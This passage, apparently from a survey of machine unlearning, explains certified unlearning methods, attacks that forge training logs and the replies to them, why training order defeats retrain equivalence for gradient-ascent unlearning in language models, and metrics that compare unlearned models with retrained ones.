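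For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, that requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the leftover gradient. In the example the leftover gradient is 6, so retrained outputs would scatter around 4 with a standard deviation of 4.4. That is too much noise to be useful with four data points, but the leftover gradient shrinks as the data set grows. Leftover gradients from successive deletions add up, so the operator keeps a running total and retrains once it is too large for the noise to mask.

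A model trained this way is less accurate from the start. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, each using less than 1/250 of the computation of a training run. In a smaller experiment on digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections, which fits the earlier finding that retraining changes memorised examples most. The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that had the same noise in its loss, and ordinary retraining would have produced a better model than that.

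### Descent-to-Delete

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, get a similar guarantee from plain gradient descent. They assume that the loss on each example curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction (strong convexity), that its curvature never exceeds $M$ (smoothness), and that its slope never exceeds $L$.

The proof starts from how little one deletion can move the optimum. With $n$ training examples, the best weights before and after the deletion are at most

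$$\frac{2L}{mn}$$

apart. One example contributes only a small part of the total slope, and the curvature of the other examples' losses resists the change. The old model is therefore already near its target.

Gradient descent on the retained data then shrinks the gap. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most $\gamma = (M-m)/(M+m)$. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in Guo and colleagues' bound.) If $M$ is nine times $m$, $\gamma$ is 0.8, so ten steps leave at most about 11% of the distance and twenty leave at most about 1%.

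A long series of deletions might still let small errors build up. Let $s$ be the furthest that one deletion can move the optimum, and suppose the operator takes $I$ steps after each request. An error of $e$ before the request becomes at most $\gamma^I(e + s)$ afterwards. If $e$ was no larger than

$$\frac{s\,\gamma^I}{1-\gamma^I},$$

the new error is no larger than that either, however many requests have come before. Retraining by gradient descent also stops slightly short of the optimum. With enough steps it stays within the same limit, so the two models are at most twice that distance apart. Gaussian noise in proportion to this distance makes them hard to tell apart, and Neel and colleagues add it to both models before publication.

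The operator keeps a copy of the model without the added noise as the starting point for the next deletion. The guarantee does not cover this secret copy, so anyone who breaks into the training system may still find traces of deleted data in it. In a variant without a secret copy, the operator continues from the noisy published model and takes some extra steps to recover from the noise.

Unlearning saves only a modest amount of computation. Gradient descent needs more passes over the data to reach the same accuracy from scratch, but the number of extra passes grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. The proof depends on strong convexity, which also makes models easy to retrain.

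### Deep networks break the assumptions

Strong convexity fails in the four-weight model from the previous section because the retained loss is flat in one direction, so $m = 0$ and the bound $2L/(mn)$ is infinite. Real networks also have many equally good solutions, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any output. Many networks use activation functions with a kink, where the gradient jumps, so no finite $M$ exists.

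One attempted repair is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the curvature matrix has an inverse. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this damped Newton step, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for non-convex models in 2024. In the four-weight model, damping makes the step computable, but the retained loss still has zero gradient, so the step leaves the 20 unchanged. Any certificate then has to come from noise and from assumptions about how much distance the noise must cover. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues object that the method requires the smallest curvature at a unique optimal model, which an operator of a deep network does not know. Other methods for non-convex losses require the smoothness constant, and one needs noise that grows exponentially with it.

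Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing most of the network. A network trained on public data turns each image into a list of features, and only a linear model on top of those features is trained on the private data. The convex proof applies to this linear model. The design is sensible when good public features exist. When they don't, the operator can train the feature network with differential privacy. On photographs of house numbers, with a strict total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, against 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

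### Certified methods for non-convex models

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the loss. They limit the distance by shrinking the original model's weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$. A retrained model treated in the same way would also have a length of at most $C_0$, so the two are at most $2C_0$ apart. The simplest certified method adds enough noise in one step to mask this whole distance. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise added to every weight has a standard deviation of about $9.7\,C_0$, almost ten times the maximum length of the entire weight vector.

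Their main method spreads the noise over $T$ steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. Each step shortens the gradient to a length of at most $C_1$, moves the weights with step size $\eta$, and adds fresh noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,(C_0 + C_1 \eta T)^2.$$

Clipping the gradients limits how quickly two runs drift apart, and the noise added at each step masks the difference between their starting points. Taking more steps reduces the noise needed per step until the allowance for drift, $C_1 \eta T$, outgrows $C_0$. A second version clips the weights after each step instead. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) includes this version among the methods whose $\varepsilon$ it estimates by experiment. Once the noisy steps meet the target, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set repairs the model without bringing the deleted examples back, because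 it never uses them.

The experiments used very small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, and deleted a random tenth of the data. In the plotted CIFAR-10 run, the noisy stage cut accuracy to almost zero, and fine-tuning then overtook retraining within about one epoch (a pass through the data). The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

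| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise all at once | Shortened gradients | Shortened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The advantage over retraining narrows as the target accuracy rises, and Koloskova and colleagues accept that retraining may be the best choice when there is enough computing power. With a larger network whose frozen layers were trained on public data, their method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. The method also needs the retain set, and the noise it adds does more damage as the number of weights grows.

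The proof assumes nothing about the two starting models except that both lie within $C_0$, so it also holds when one of them has all its weights set to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, if the original model reaches some accuracy 99% of the time after the noise and fine-tuning, the all-zero model must reach it at least 97% of the time. This casts some doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' explanation that the quick recovery comes from information that survives from the original training. Such information can make little difference under a certificate this strong, and the scale of the starting weights or the extra regularisation may explain more of the gain.

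Their certificate also uses a different standard of comparison, since it compares unlearning applied to the original model with the same unlearning applied to a retrained model. A procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same blank model would pass with $\varepsilon = 0$. The guarantee therefore covers the removal of information about the deleted data, but only experiments can show whether the unlearned model performs like an ordinary retrained model.

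Less noise is enough if the original and retrained models are closer than $2C_0$. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) sets the noise according to that smaller distance. The guarantee then holds only if the two models are that close, and the experiments rely on an estimate of the distance. This brings back a form of the missing-targets problem, since the operator needs to know how close the original model is to a retrained model that nobody has trained.

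*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) proves that unlearning is an easy optimisation problem when the unlearned model predicts the deleted data well. Its curvature-based method provably converges quickly for linear models such as logistic regression.

### How accurate a certified model can be

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, set aside computing time and study the best accuracy that any unlearning method could achieve. They measure excess risk, which is how much worse a model does on fresh data than the best possible model. For $k$ deletions from $n$ examples and a model with $d$ weights, the lowest achievable worst-case excess risk is, up to factors that depend on the loss,

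$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

The first term arises in any learning from a finite sample, and the second comes from unlearning. Retraining from scratch gives the same expression without the exponential factor.

That factor is close to 1 unless $\varepsilon$ is at least comparable to the number of weights. For a model with 1,000 weights, a million examples and 10,000 deletions, the first term is 0.000001 and retraining's second term is 0.0001, so the second term, which comes from unlearning, dominates. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the best possible method lowers the second term by about 0.2%. A tenfold reduction would require $\varepsilon$ of about 1,150, which would let two probabilities differ by a factor of up to $e^{1150}$ and so give no useful privacy. For strongly convex losses, a method with a meaningful certificate can therefore save computation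 but cannot make the model much more accurate than retraining would. The theorem does not cover deep networks.

### Forging a training record

A certificate covers a procedure, but a person who asked for a deletion normally sees at most the resulting model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the weights cannot prove that the owner carried out the deletion, because training may produce the same weights with or without the deleted example.

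Their argument concerns training logs, in which an owner can record the weights at every step and the minibatch that produced the next update. An auditor repeats the steps and accepts the log if each result falls within a small tolerance of the recorded one. A log in which no minibatch contains the deleted example looks like proof of retraining. To forge one, the owner keeps all the recorded weights and replaces each minibatch that contained the example with another that gives nearly the same update.

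Suppose the one-weight model's training data also include 10 and 14, and it trains on two numbers at a time. At any given weight, the gradient depends only on the pair's average. The pairs (4, 20) and (10, 14) both average 12, so they produce the same update. An owner who has to delete the 20 can replace (4, 20) with (10, 14) in the log without changing the model.

Networks rarely allow such a neat exchange, but large minibatches make a close one likely. The gradient of a minibatch is an average over $b$ examples, so its variance is $\sigma^2/b$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance for single examples. The probability that it lies more than $\tau$ from the overall mean is at most

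$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $b = 10{,}000$, this is 1%. Two minibatches that both lie within $\tau$ of the mean are within $2\tau$ of each other, so one can replace the other at that tolerance. Because a training run has a finite number of steps, the probability that every step has a substitute approaches 1 as $b$ grows. The strongest form of the theorem assumes that the owner can choose any minibatch size and draw unlimited data from the same source.

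Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For an update that had used a chosen image, they drew random minibatches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about $10^{-6}$. Even when they restricted the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the difference stayed below $10^{-4}$.

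These errors are small, but so is the effect of one image in a minibatch of 1,000. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, an image whose gradient has length 0.1 moves the weights by only $10^{-6}$ in one step. A forged update with an error of that size may leave out the image's whole contribution.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can credibly claim only to have run a particular unlearning algorithm, and that an outsider must be able to check the claim. They apply this to certified methods too, because a proof about an algorithm doesn't help anyone who cannot confirm that the owner ran it.

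### How good the forgeries are

Whether a forged log would fool an auditor depends on the tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Baluta and colleagues argued for a tolerance of zero, because a computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result. Baluta and colleagues also proved that the existing attacks could not produce an exact match on the models and data in question.

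Suliman and colleagues think requiring zero error is too strict as a general rule. They got identical results when they repeated training on the same hardware and software with automatic speed tuning turned off. But on a different graphics processor, honest recomputation gave errors of up to about $10^{-6}$, because a change in the order of additions changed the rounding.

They therefore compared forging errors with these ordinary reproduction errors on four networks trained on tables, images and text. When every example in a minibatch had to be replaced, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error at standard precision, and still about 100 times larger at the coarsest precision they tried. An auditor who had measured normal rounding errors would catch these forgeries easily.

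Replacing a single example was harder to detect. The forging error was sometimes nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error and sometimes only about ten times. At the coarsest precision the two were occasionally the same size. Examples that the model already fitted well were the easiest to replace, because their gradients were small. This case is more relevant than replacing a whole minibatch, since a deletion request may concern just one person's record, and the attack fails less reliably here than the whole-minibatch results suggest. The owner must also replace the example successfully at every step that used it, including early steps, when its gradient was large.

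Better attacks might use examples from outside the existing training set. Suliman and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks, no two different single examples with ordinary class labels give the same gradient. For larger minibatches, they prove that if the first hidden layer is small enough, infinitely many altered minibatches give exactly the same gradient as the original, though the altered images may contain impossible pixel values. They know of no efficient way to find an altered minibatch with only valid pixel values, and they conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible.

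Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. For data with $d$ features and a gradient tolerance of $\tau$, they prove under mild conditions that the volume of data points able to forge a given example shrinks at least as fast as

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ counts the directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If $d - r = 100$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is $10^{-100}$, apart from constant factors. A randomly drawn data point has almost no chance of working, and Dixit and colleagues suggest that an auditor could recognise engineered replacements because they would look unlike natural data.

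The bound implies that forgeries are unlikely to arise by accident, but an owner can search for one deliberately. The bound also assumes that the data do not cluster too tightly, whereas real datasets contain near-copies. Dixit and colleagues also prove that, for strongly convex losses, replacing an example with one far from it can leave the final model almost unchanged if the gradients match closely enough.

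### One model and a distribution of models

The replies weaken forging as a practical attack on training logs, but they do not refute its main point, that a model's weights do not identify the data that produced them. Thudi and colleagues overstate this point when they say that it invalidates approximate unlearning in general. The formal definition compares how often two procedures produce each possible model, and those frequencies can differ greatly even when both procedures can produce the same model.

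Suppose the one-weight model's output varies with the random seed, with a mean of 8 for original models, a mean of 4 for retrained ones, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. An output of 6 is equally likely from either, so it gives no evidence of which kind of model produced it, and an owner who did nothing could pass that model off as retrained. But original models give outputs above 10 about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for retrained models. Doing nothing is therefore a poor unlearning procedure, even though it sometimes produces a model that retraining could have produced.

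Thudi and colleagues try to extend their argument to distributions. An owner who chose the replacement minibatches with suitable probabilities could make forged logs exactly as frequent as the real ones. But that owner would no longer be drawing minibatches at random, and so would be using a different training procedure. The objection shows that "the retrained model" has a clear meaning only once the training procedure, including how it draws minibatches, is fixed. The distribution of retrained models is then well defined.

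Checking that an owner followed the procedure is easiest in the convex case. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a version of Descent-to-Delete that an auditor can certify by confirming that the gradient on the retained data is small and that the owner added the noise. When the loss has only one optimum, a small gradient means that the model is near it, however the model was trained. The check requires computing one gradient per retained example.

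A deep network offers no such shortcut, so an auditor has to check the training run itself. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) have the owner retrain the model and prove each computation cryptographically, without revealing the data or the model. They point out that this proof is not enough if the owner can pick convenient minibatches, so they propose drawing them with randomness that anyone can verify and the owner cannot influence. This approach gives up the speed that was the reason for approximate unlearning.

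Verifiable randomness doesn't help if the retain set contains a near-copy of the deleted example with almost the same gradient. Wang and colleagues add a check that flags such copies as a forging risk. But a copy that legitimately remains in the data is not a failure of unlearning when the standard is a retrained model.

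## Why the order of training can leave no single target

Developers train language models in stages, perhaps on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Training on the same data in a different order produces a different model, so the retrained model used to judge unlearning depends on that order. Someone who has only the finished weights usually can't tell which order the developer used.

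Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that this prevents a class of methods they call local from matching the retrained model. Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are all local when they run without a loss on the retain set. Local methods suit very large models because the computation they need does not grow with the amount of retained data.

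To measure closeness, they take the average squared distance between two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs:

$$d(w_u, w_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\text{Pred}(w_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(w_r, x_i)\big\|^2.$$

An unlearned model $w_u$ has retrain equivalence if its distance from the retrained model $w_r$ is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a distance between predictions and has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ in a certificate.)

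### Two orders, one forget set

The proof concerns linear regression in two stages, $A$ and $B$. Each stage fits its own data while a penalty holds the weights near their previous values:

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \mu\|w - w_{\text{prev}}\|^2.$$

The same recipe applies to the one-weight model. Let stage $A$ contain only the number 8 and stage $B$ only the number 20, with $\mu = 1$ and a starting output of 0. Each stage moves the output halfway to its number. Training on $A$ and then $B$ gives 4 and then 12, while training on $B$ and then $A$ gives 10 and then 9. If someone asks to delete the 20, only stage $A$ remains, so the retrained model outputs 4 regardless of the original order.

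Each step of gradient ascent on the 20, again with a step size of 0.1, multiplies the gap between the two models by 1.2.

| Ascent steps | 20 came last | 20 came first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 10.40 | 6.80 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 8.48 | 4.16 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 6.18 | 0.99 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 3.41 | −2.81 | 6.22 |

One model is nearly right after two steps and the other after four, so no single number of steps suits both. The update rule does not distinguish between the two models.

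With many weights the calculation is much the same. Both models take ascent steps on the same $k$ forget examples $X_U$, and when one update is subtracted from the other the labels cancel. The difference $\Delta w$ between the models after $t$ steps is therefore

$$\Delta w_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^t \Delta w_0.$$

Differences in the directions that the forget examples span grow at every step, and differences in all other directions stay as they were. If each step multiplies a difference by 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by about 117, and the squared distance by nearly 14,000. Yu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that holds from some step $t_0$ onwards:

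$$d \ge \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U \Delta w_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}.$$

Here $P_U \Delta w_0$ is the part of the initial difference in the forget directions, $\sigma_U$ measures how much those directions affect the test predictions, and $\rho_\star$ is an average growth rate. With data from continuous distributions, the initial difference is almost never zero. Once $d$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, the two models cannot both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model.

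Gradient ascent causes the exponential growth. The order of training only creates a difference for it to amplify, as does varying the seed. When Yu and colleagues ran unlearning on one language model with four seeds, the spread between seeds was narrow at first and widened steadily.

The theorem also covers gradient ascent alone. In the one-weight example, NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ slows the ascent, and after five steps the outputs are about 9.8 and 6.7. They are still roughly 3 apart, compared with 7.5 under plain ascent, and neither is close to 4.

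### Language models trained in four orders

Long runs of gradient ascent make a language model collapse, so Yu and colleagues tested whether training order matters within the first few unlearning updates. They fine-tuned five pretrained Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: instruction following, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals, which were the forget set, came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept their order. They then applied one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to each of the 20 resulting models.

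The side effects depended heavily on the order of training. Under gradient ascent, the Qwen 14B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by about 6 percentage points when the refusals came first and fell by more than 22 when they came third. For Llama 13B, accuracy rose in all four orders, by 12 to 36 points.

The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. These are the scores under gradient ascent, grouped by when the refusals appeared in training.

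| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

If the logarithms are natural, Llama 1B's score of 7.893 means the refusals became about 2,700 times less likely, and the score of 0.178 means they became only 1.2 times less likely. The negative score means refusals became more likely.

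Unlearning is slowest when it directly follows training on the forget set, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. Across all three methods, the last position has the lowest score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. They mention only one exception, but their table has two, both with SimNPO. The effect is limited to the last position, with no steady trend among the other three. For Qwen 14B, the first position was nearly as slow as the last.

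The one-weight model behaves similarly. The model trained on the 20 last is closer to 20, so its gradient is smaller and its first ascent step covers 1.6 instead of 2.2. Yu and colleagues suggest something like this for language models, since the learning rate falls towards the end of training and may leave the model especially well fitted to its last dataset. But that can't be the full explanation, because some of their models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged. The effect held at every learning rate they tried for Qwen 1.5B, but only at the larger ones for a Llama model.

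The order of training also affected whether unlearning one wording made its paraphrase unlikely. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama 3B model to give three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They then unlearned one of the offers. In four of the six possible training orders, only that offer became unlikely. In the two orders that began with the unlearned offer, its paraphrase became unlikely as well.

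They describe the narrower result as superficial forgetting and usually undesirable. That is reasonable for safety. But judged against a retrained model, the narrower result is preferable, because the paraphrase was in the retain set and would still be likely after retraining.

None of these experiments includes a retrained model. Yu and colleagues compare the four versions with one another and say they are not trying to find which ends up closest to retraining. This limits what the forget scores can show. Each score is a drop from that model's own starting point, and models that start in different places should drop by different amounts, as in the one-weight example, where the right drops are 8 and 5. Unequal scores are therefore not a failure in themselves, but it is a bad sign if the model that should drop most drops least.

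### A separate reference for each history

One could object that the theorem's test is unfair. Two models with different training histories could each have their own retrained reference, produced by repeating that model's stages in their original order without the forget set. Nobody would then expect the two models to end up the same.

This changes nothing for the language-model experiments, because the three retained datasets always came in the same order and removing the refusals leaves the same training run in all four cases. Apart from seed variation, the four references are therefore the same model, and Yu and colleagues could have trained it once for each base model. Likewise, both histories in the two-stage example have a reference of 4.

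The objection does hold in other cases. Suppose there are two retained stages, containing 8 and 4, and the 20 always comes last. Retraining on 8 and then 4 gives an output of 4, and retraining on 4 and then 8 gives 5. With the 20 added at the end, the original models output 12 and 12.5. One ascent step of size 0.5 takes them to 4 and 5, each matching its own retrained reference.

This is no accident. At the end of a stage, the gradient of that stage's loss is zero, and rearranging the equation gives

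$$w_{\text{prev}} = w + \frac{1}{\mu}X^\top(Xw - y).$$

The right-hand side is a single step of gradient ascent, so in this setting one ascent step of the right size exactly reverses the most recent stage. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares both models with one shared target. But the operator has to know from the training history that the forget set came last and how strong the penalty was.

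A second step of the same size spoils the match by taking the outputs to −12 and −10. In linear regression, each step of gradient ascent increases a model's errors on the forget set by at least a constant factor, unless those errors are exactly zero. With enough steps, the model must therefore move away from any fixed reference, shared or separate. Using separate references can allow a match after a few well-chosen steps, but not after a long run.

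### Missing information about the retained data

A more basic obstacle remains whatever the order of training. Without stages or a penalty, the one-weight model outputs 8 when trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20, and also when trained on 2, 2 and 20. Retraining without the 20 gives 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. A method that has only the 8 and the 20 must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one.

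In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove results of this kind for several standard learning algorithms, including medians and linear classifiers. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a common linear classifier, the possible targets can be arbitrarily far apart. A method that uses only the model and the forget set therefore cannot have a finite certificate that holds for every dataset, unless its output is useless.

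The solution is for the model to store more information about its training data than it needs for prediction. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more, including for a simple classifier that stores a single number, the smallest example with a positive label. To support deletions of up to $m$ examples with little error, this classifier may need to store roughly $m$ times as much information.

This is a stronger objection to local unlearning than the exponential growth, because it applies to any update rule and to a single step. But it concerns the worst case, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what large networks memorise anyway.

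### Giving up one of three aims

Yu and colleagues call the result an impossibility triangle. An unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: path-independence (it works without knowing the training history), retrain equivalence and locality. Their claim does not cover methods that use retained data, change the training process in advance, or have certificates resting on stronger assumptions or more access.

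Giving up locality means using retained data. In the two-stage example, retraining would minimise the loss $(w-8)^2 + w^2$. Each step of descent on this loss multiplies the gap between the two models by 0.6, and both converge to 4. The effect of their training histories disappears because the loss has only one minimum. A deep network's loss has no single minimum, so plain descent can leave differences between the models.

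Adding an ascent term, as NegGrad+ does, shifts the minimum. With an ascent weight of 0.1 on the 20, both models settle at 3.16 instead of 4. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) derives this kind of gap for linear regression in general. The gap depends on the retrained model's errors on the forget set and on how strongly the forget examples are tied to the inputs in question. For logistic regression, *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports that combining descent with ascent can leave a model further from the retrained model than the original was.

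Another choice is to give up path-independence and keep records of training. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study models that learn a series of tasks with the same kind of penalty. Their reference model is retrained on the remaining tasks in their original order, so each training history has its own target. During training, they store each task's change to the weights and an estimate of its curvature. When a deletion request arrives, they use these records to calculate a correction.

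The experiment used 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100 and trained only the last layers of a pretrained network. The corrected weights ended about 0.009 from the retrained ones, compared with 0.084 for uncorrected weights. The correction took 269 seconds in its fastest form, against 951 for retraining, but used about six times as much memory.

The uncorrected model can be a reasonable choice. Hu and colleagues prove that, where the loss is locally convex, the bound on a deleted task's remaining influence shrinks with every retained task that follows it. If the curvature is at least as large as the penalty, each later task at least halves the bound, so less than a thousandth of it is left after ten tasks. Data from the latest task have the most influence to remove, which makes the recency effect a bigger problem for local methods.

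The order of unlearning can also affect the result. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* shows, on two sets of small images, that the order in which gradient ascent takes the forget examples changes the balance between forgetting and damage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the order of whole deletion requests in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* and prove that early requests matter less and less if every update shrinks the differences between models. If each request shrinks a difference to 80% of its previous size, about 11% of it remains after ten further requests. In the linear model, gradient ascent makes the differences grow instead.

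The remaining choice is to give up retrain equivalence and judge unlearned models in some other way, which Yu and colleagues seem to prefer for large models. Even then, the order of training affects the results. Princeton Language and Intelligence's *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, a web page that accompanies the paper, calls it unfair to compare unlearning methods without considering the order, because methods respond to it differently. Tests that teach a language model the forget set in a short final stage place that data where local methods were slowest in these experiments. A method's score on such a test may poorly predict how it would handle data from earlier in training.

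## Scores that compare a model with one or many retrained models

Where no proof is available, researchers measure closeness to retraining by experiment. Many papers compare the unlearned model's accuracy with that of only one or a few retrained models. Testing the formal definition takes hundreds of retrained models, because the definition compares distributions.

### Accuracy gaps

The accuracy gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the same examples. A gap on the forget set means under-forgetting or over-forgetting. A gap on the retain or test set usually means that unlearning damaged the model. In their report on the 2023 competition, Triantafillou and colleagues call the forget-set gap arguably the most common measure of forgetting.

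Two models can have a gap of zero and still disagree, because errors on different examples can cancel. Suppose a retrained model's confidence in the correct label is 0.9 for one deleted photograph and 0.3 for another, while an unlearned model's is 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Both models have a mean confidence of 0.6 and, if there are only two classes, an accuracy of one out of two. But the unlearned model has forgotten too much about the first photograph and too little about the second.

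The gap also depends on which retrained model the researcher uses. On the most memorised CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed could produce a gap of three points.

Accuracy is even less informative when the forget set is a whole class. A model retrained without any automobiles never predicts "automobile", so its accuracy on them is zero, and an unlearned model can match that by predicting any other class. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*, a 2026 paper on class removal, found that retrained models often assign the deleted examples to a similar class, such as trucks. A model that labelled every automobile a frog would have an accuracy gap of zero, even though its predictions would be very different from a retrained model's.

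### Three gaps in one number

Several scores combine the gaps on the forget, retain and test sets. The paper that introduced SalUn takes their average. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues proposed Tug-of-War, which multiplies instead:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - g_f)(1 - g_r)(1 - g_t).$$

Here $g_f$, $g_r$ and $g_t$ are the three gaps as fractions, and a perfect match scores 1. When the gaps are small, the product is close to one minus their sum, so Tug-of-War ranks methods in nearly the same order as the average gap does.

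Cadet and colleagues divide the unlearned model's accuracy on each of three sets by the retrained model's accuracy on the same set, then add up the distances of the three ratios from 1. They call the total Retention Deviation, and zero is best. An unlearned model that is ten points too accurate on the forget set adds 0.18 if the retrained model's accuracy there is 55%, but 0.43 if it is 23.4%, so the same gap counts for more on highly memorised data.

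The accuracies and Retention Deviations below come from their CIFAR-100 experiment. The average gaps and Tug-of-War scores are calculated from the rounded accuracies. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights that matter least for forgetting and retaining combined, then trains the model on the retain set.

| Model | Retain | Forget | Test | Average gap (points) | Tug-of-War | Retention Deviation |
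|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 15.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 97% | 50% | 53% | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91% | 38% | 38% | 14.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 39.7 | 0.18 | 1.61 |

The original model and Masked Small Gradients have almost the same average gap, but the original has forgotten almost nothing, while Masked Small Gradients has forgotten too much and lost 17 points of test accuracy. A paper that reports a combined score should also print the three signed gaps beside it, since this takes no extra work.

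### Distances between weights

If an unlearned model had exactly the retrained model's weights, the unlearning would have succeeded. But a large distance between their weights doesn't show that it failed, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

Suppose a tiny network with one input $x$ and two hidden units has the output $3\max(0, x) + 1\max(0, 2x)$. Its input weights are 1 and 2, and its output weights are 3 and 1. Swapping the units changes the input weights to 2 and 1 and the output weights to 1 and 3. The output is still $5x$ for every positive input, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists of weights is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Lining up matching units before measuring would reduce this distance to zero, but it would not remove differences caused by seed variation.

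Cadet and colleagues measured weight distances for the methods in their benchmark and found that the unlearned models were about equally far from the retrained models even when their performance differed greatly. The best method overall, Masked Small Gradients, was usually about as far from the retrained model as from the original. The methods also used different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks weights during training and so changes the distance whether or not the model forgets anything.

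Weight distance is more useful in the convex case, where the loss has a single minimum. For deep networks, the KL divergence between weight distributions that Golatkar and colleagues use accounts for variation between random seeds but requires more computation.

### Distances between outputs

Comparing outputs one example at a time avoids both the swapped units and the cancelling errors. Yu and colleagues do this with the average squared distance between predictions. But this measure has a different problem when it uses only one retrained model for comparison.

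Suppose that half of all retrained models give a deleted photograph's label a confidence of 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8. Two retrained models chosen at random then agree half the time and differ by 0.6 the other half, so the expected squared distance between them is 0.18. A model that always gives 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.09 from every retrained model. By this measure, it is on average half as far from a retrained model as another retrained model is, although no retrained model gives 0.5.

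The distance between two retrained models shows how much of an unlearned model's measured distance is ordinary seed variation. The unlearned model should be about as far from a retrained model as the two retrained models are from each other, 0.18 in this example, and a smaller distance isn't necessarily better.

### Why small random forget sets are too easy

Suppose a forget set contains 100 randomly chosen images, and a retrained model would classify 95 of them correctly. The original model classifies all 100 correctly, so even with no unlearning, the accuracy gap on the forget set is five points. The gaps on the other sets are probably smaller, because removing a few random images from a large data set hardly changes a model's accuracy elsewhere. The five images that retraining would change are the only evidence of forgetting, and the accuracy gap averages them with 95 images that both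 models classify correctly.

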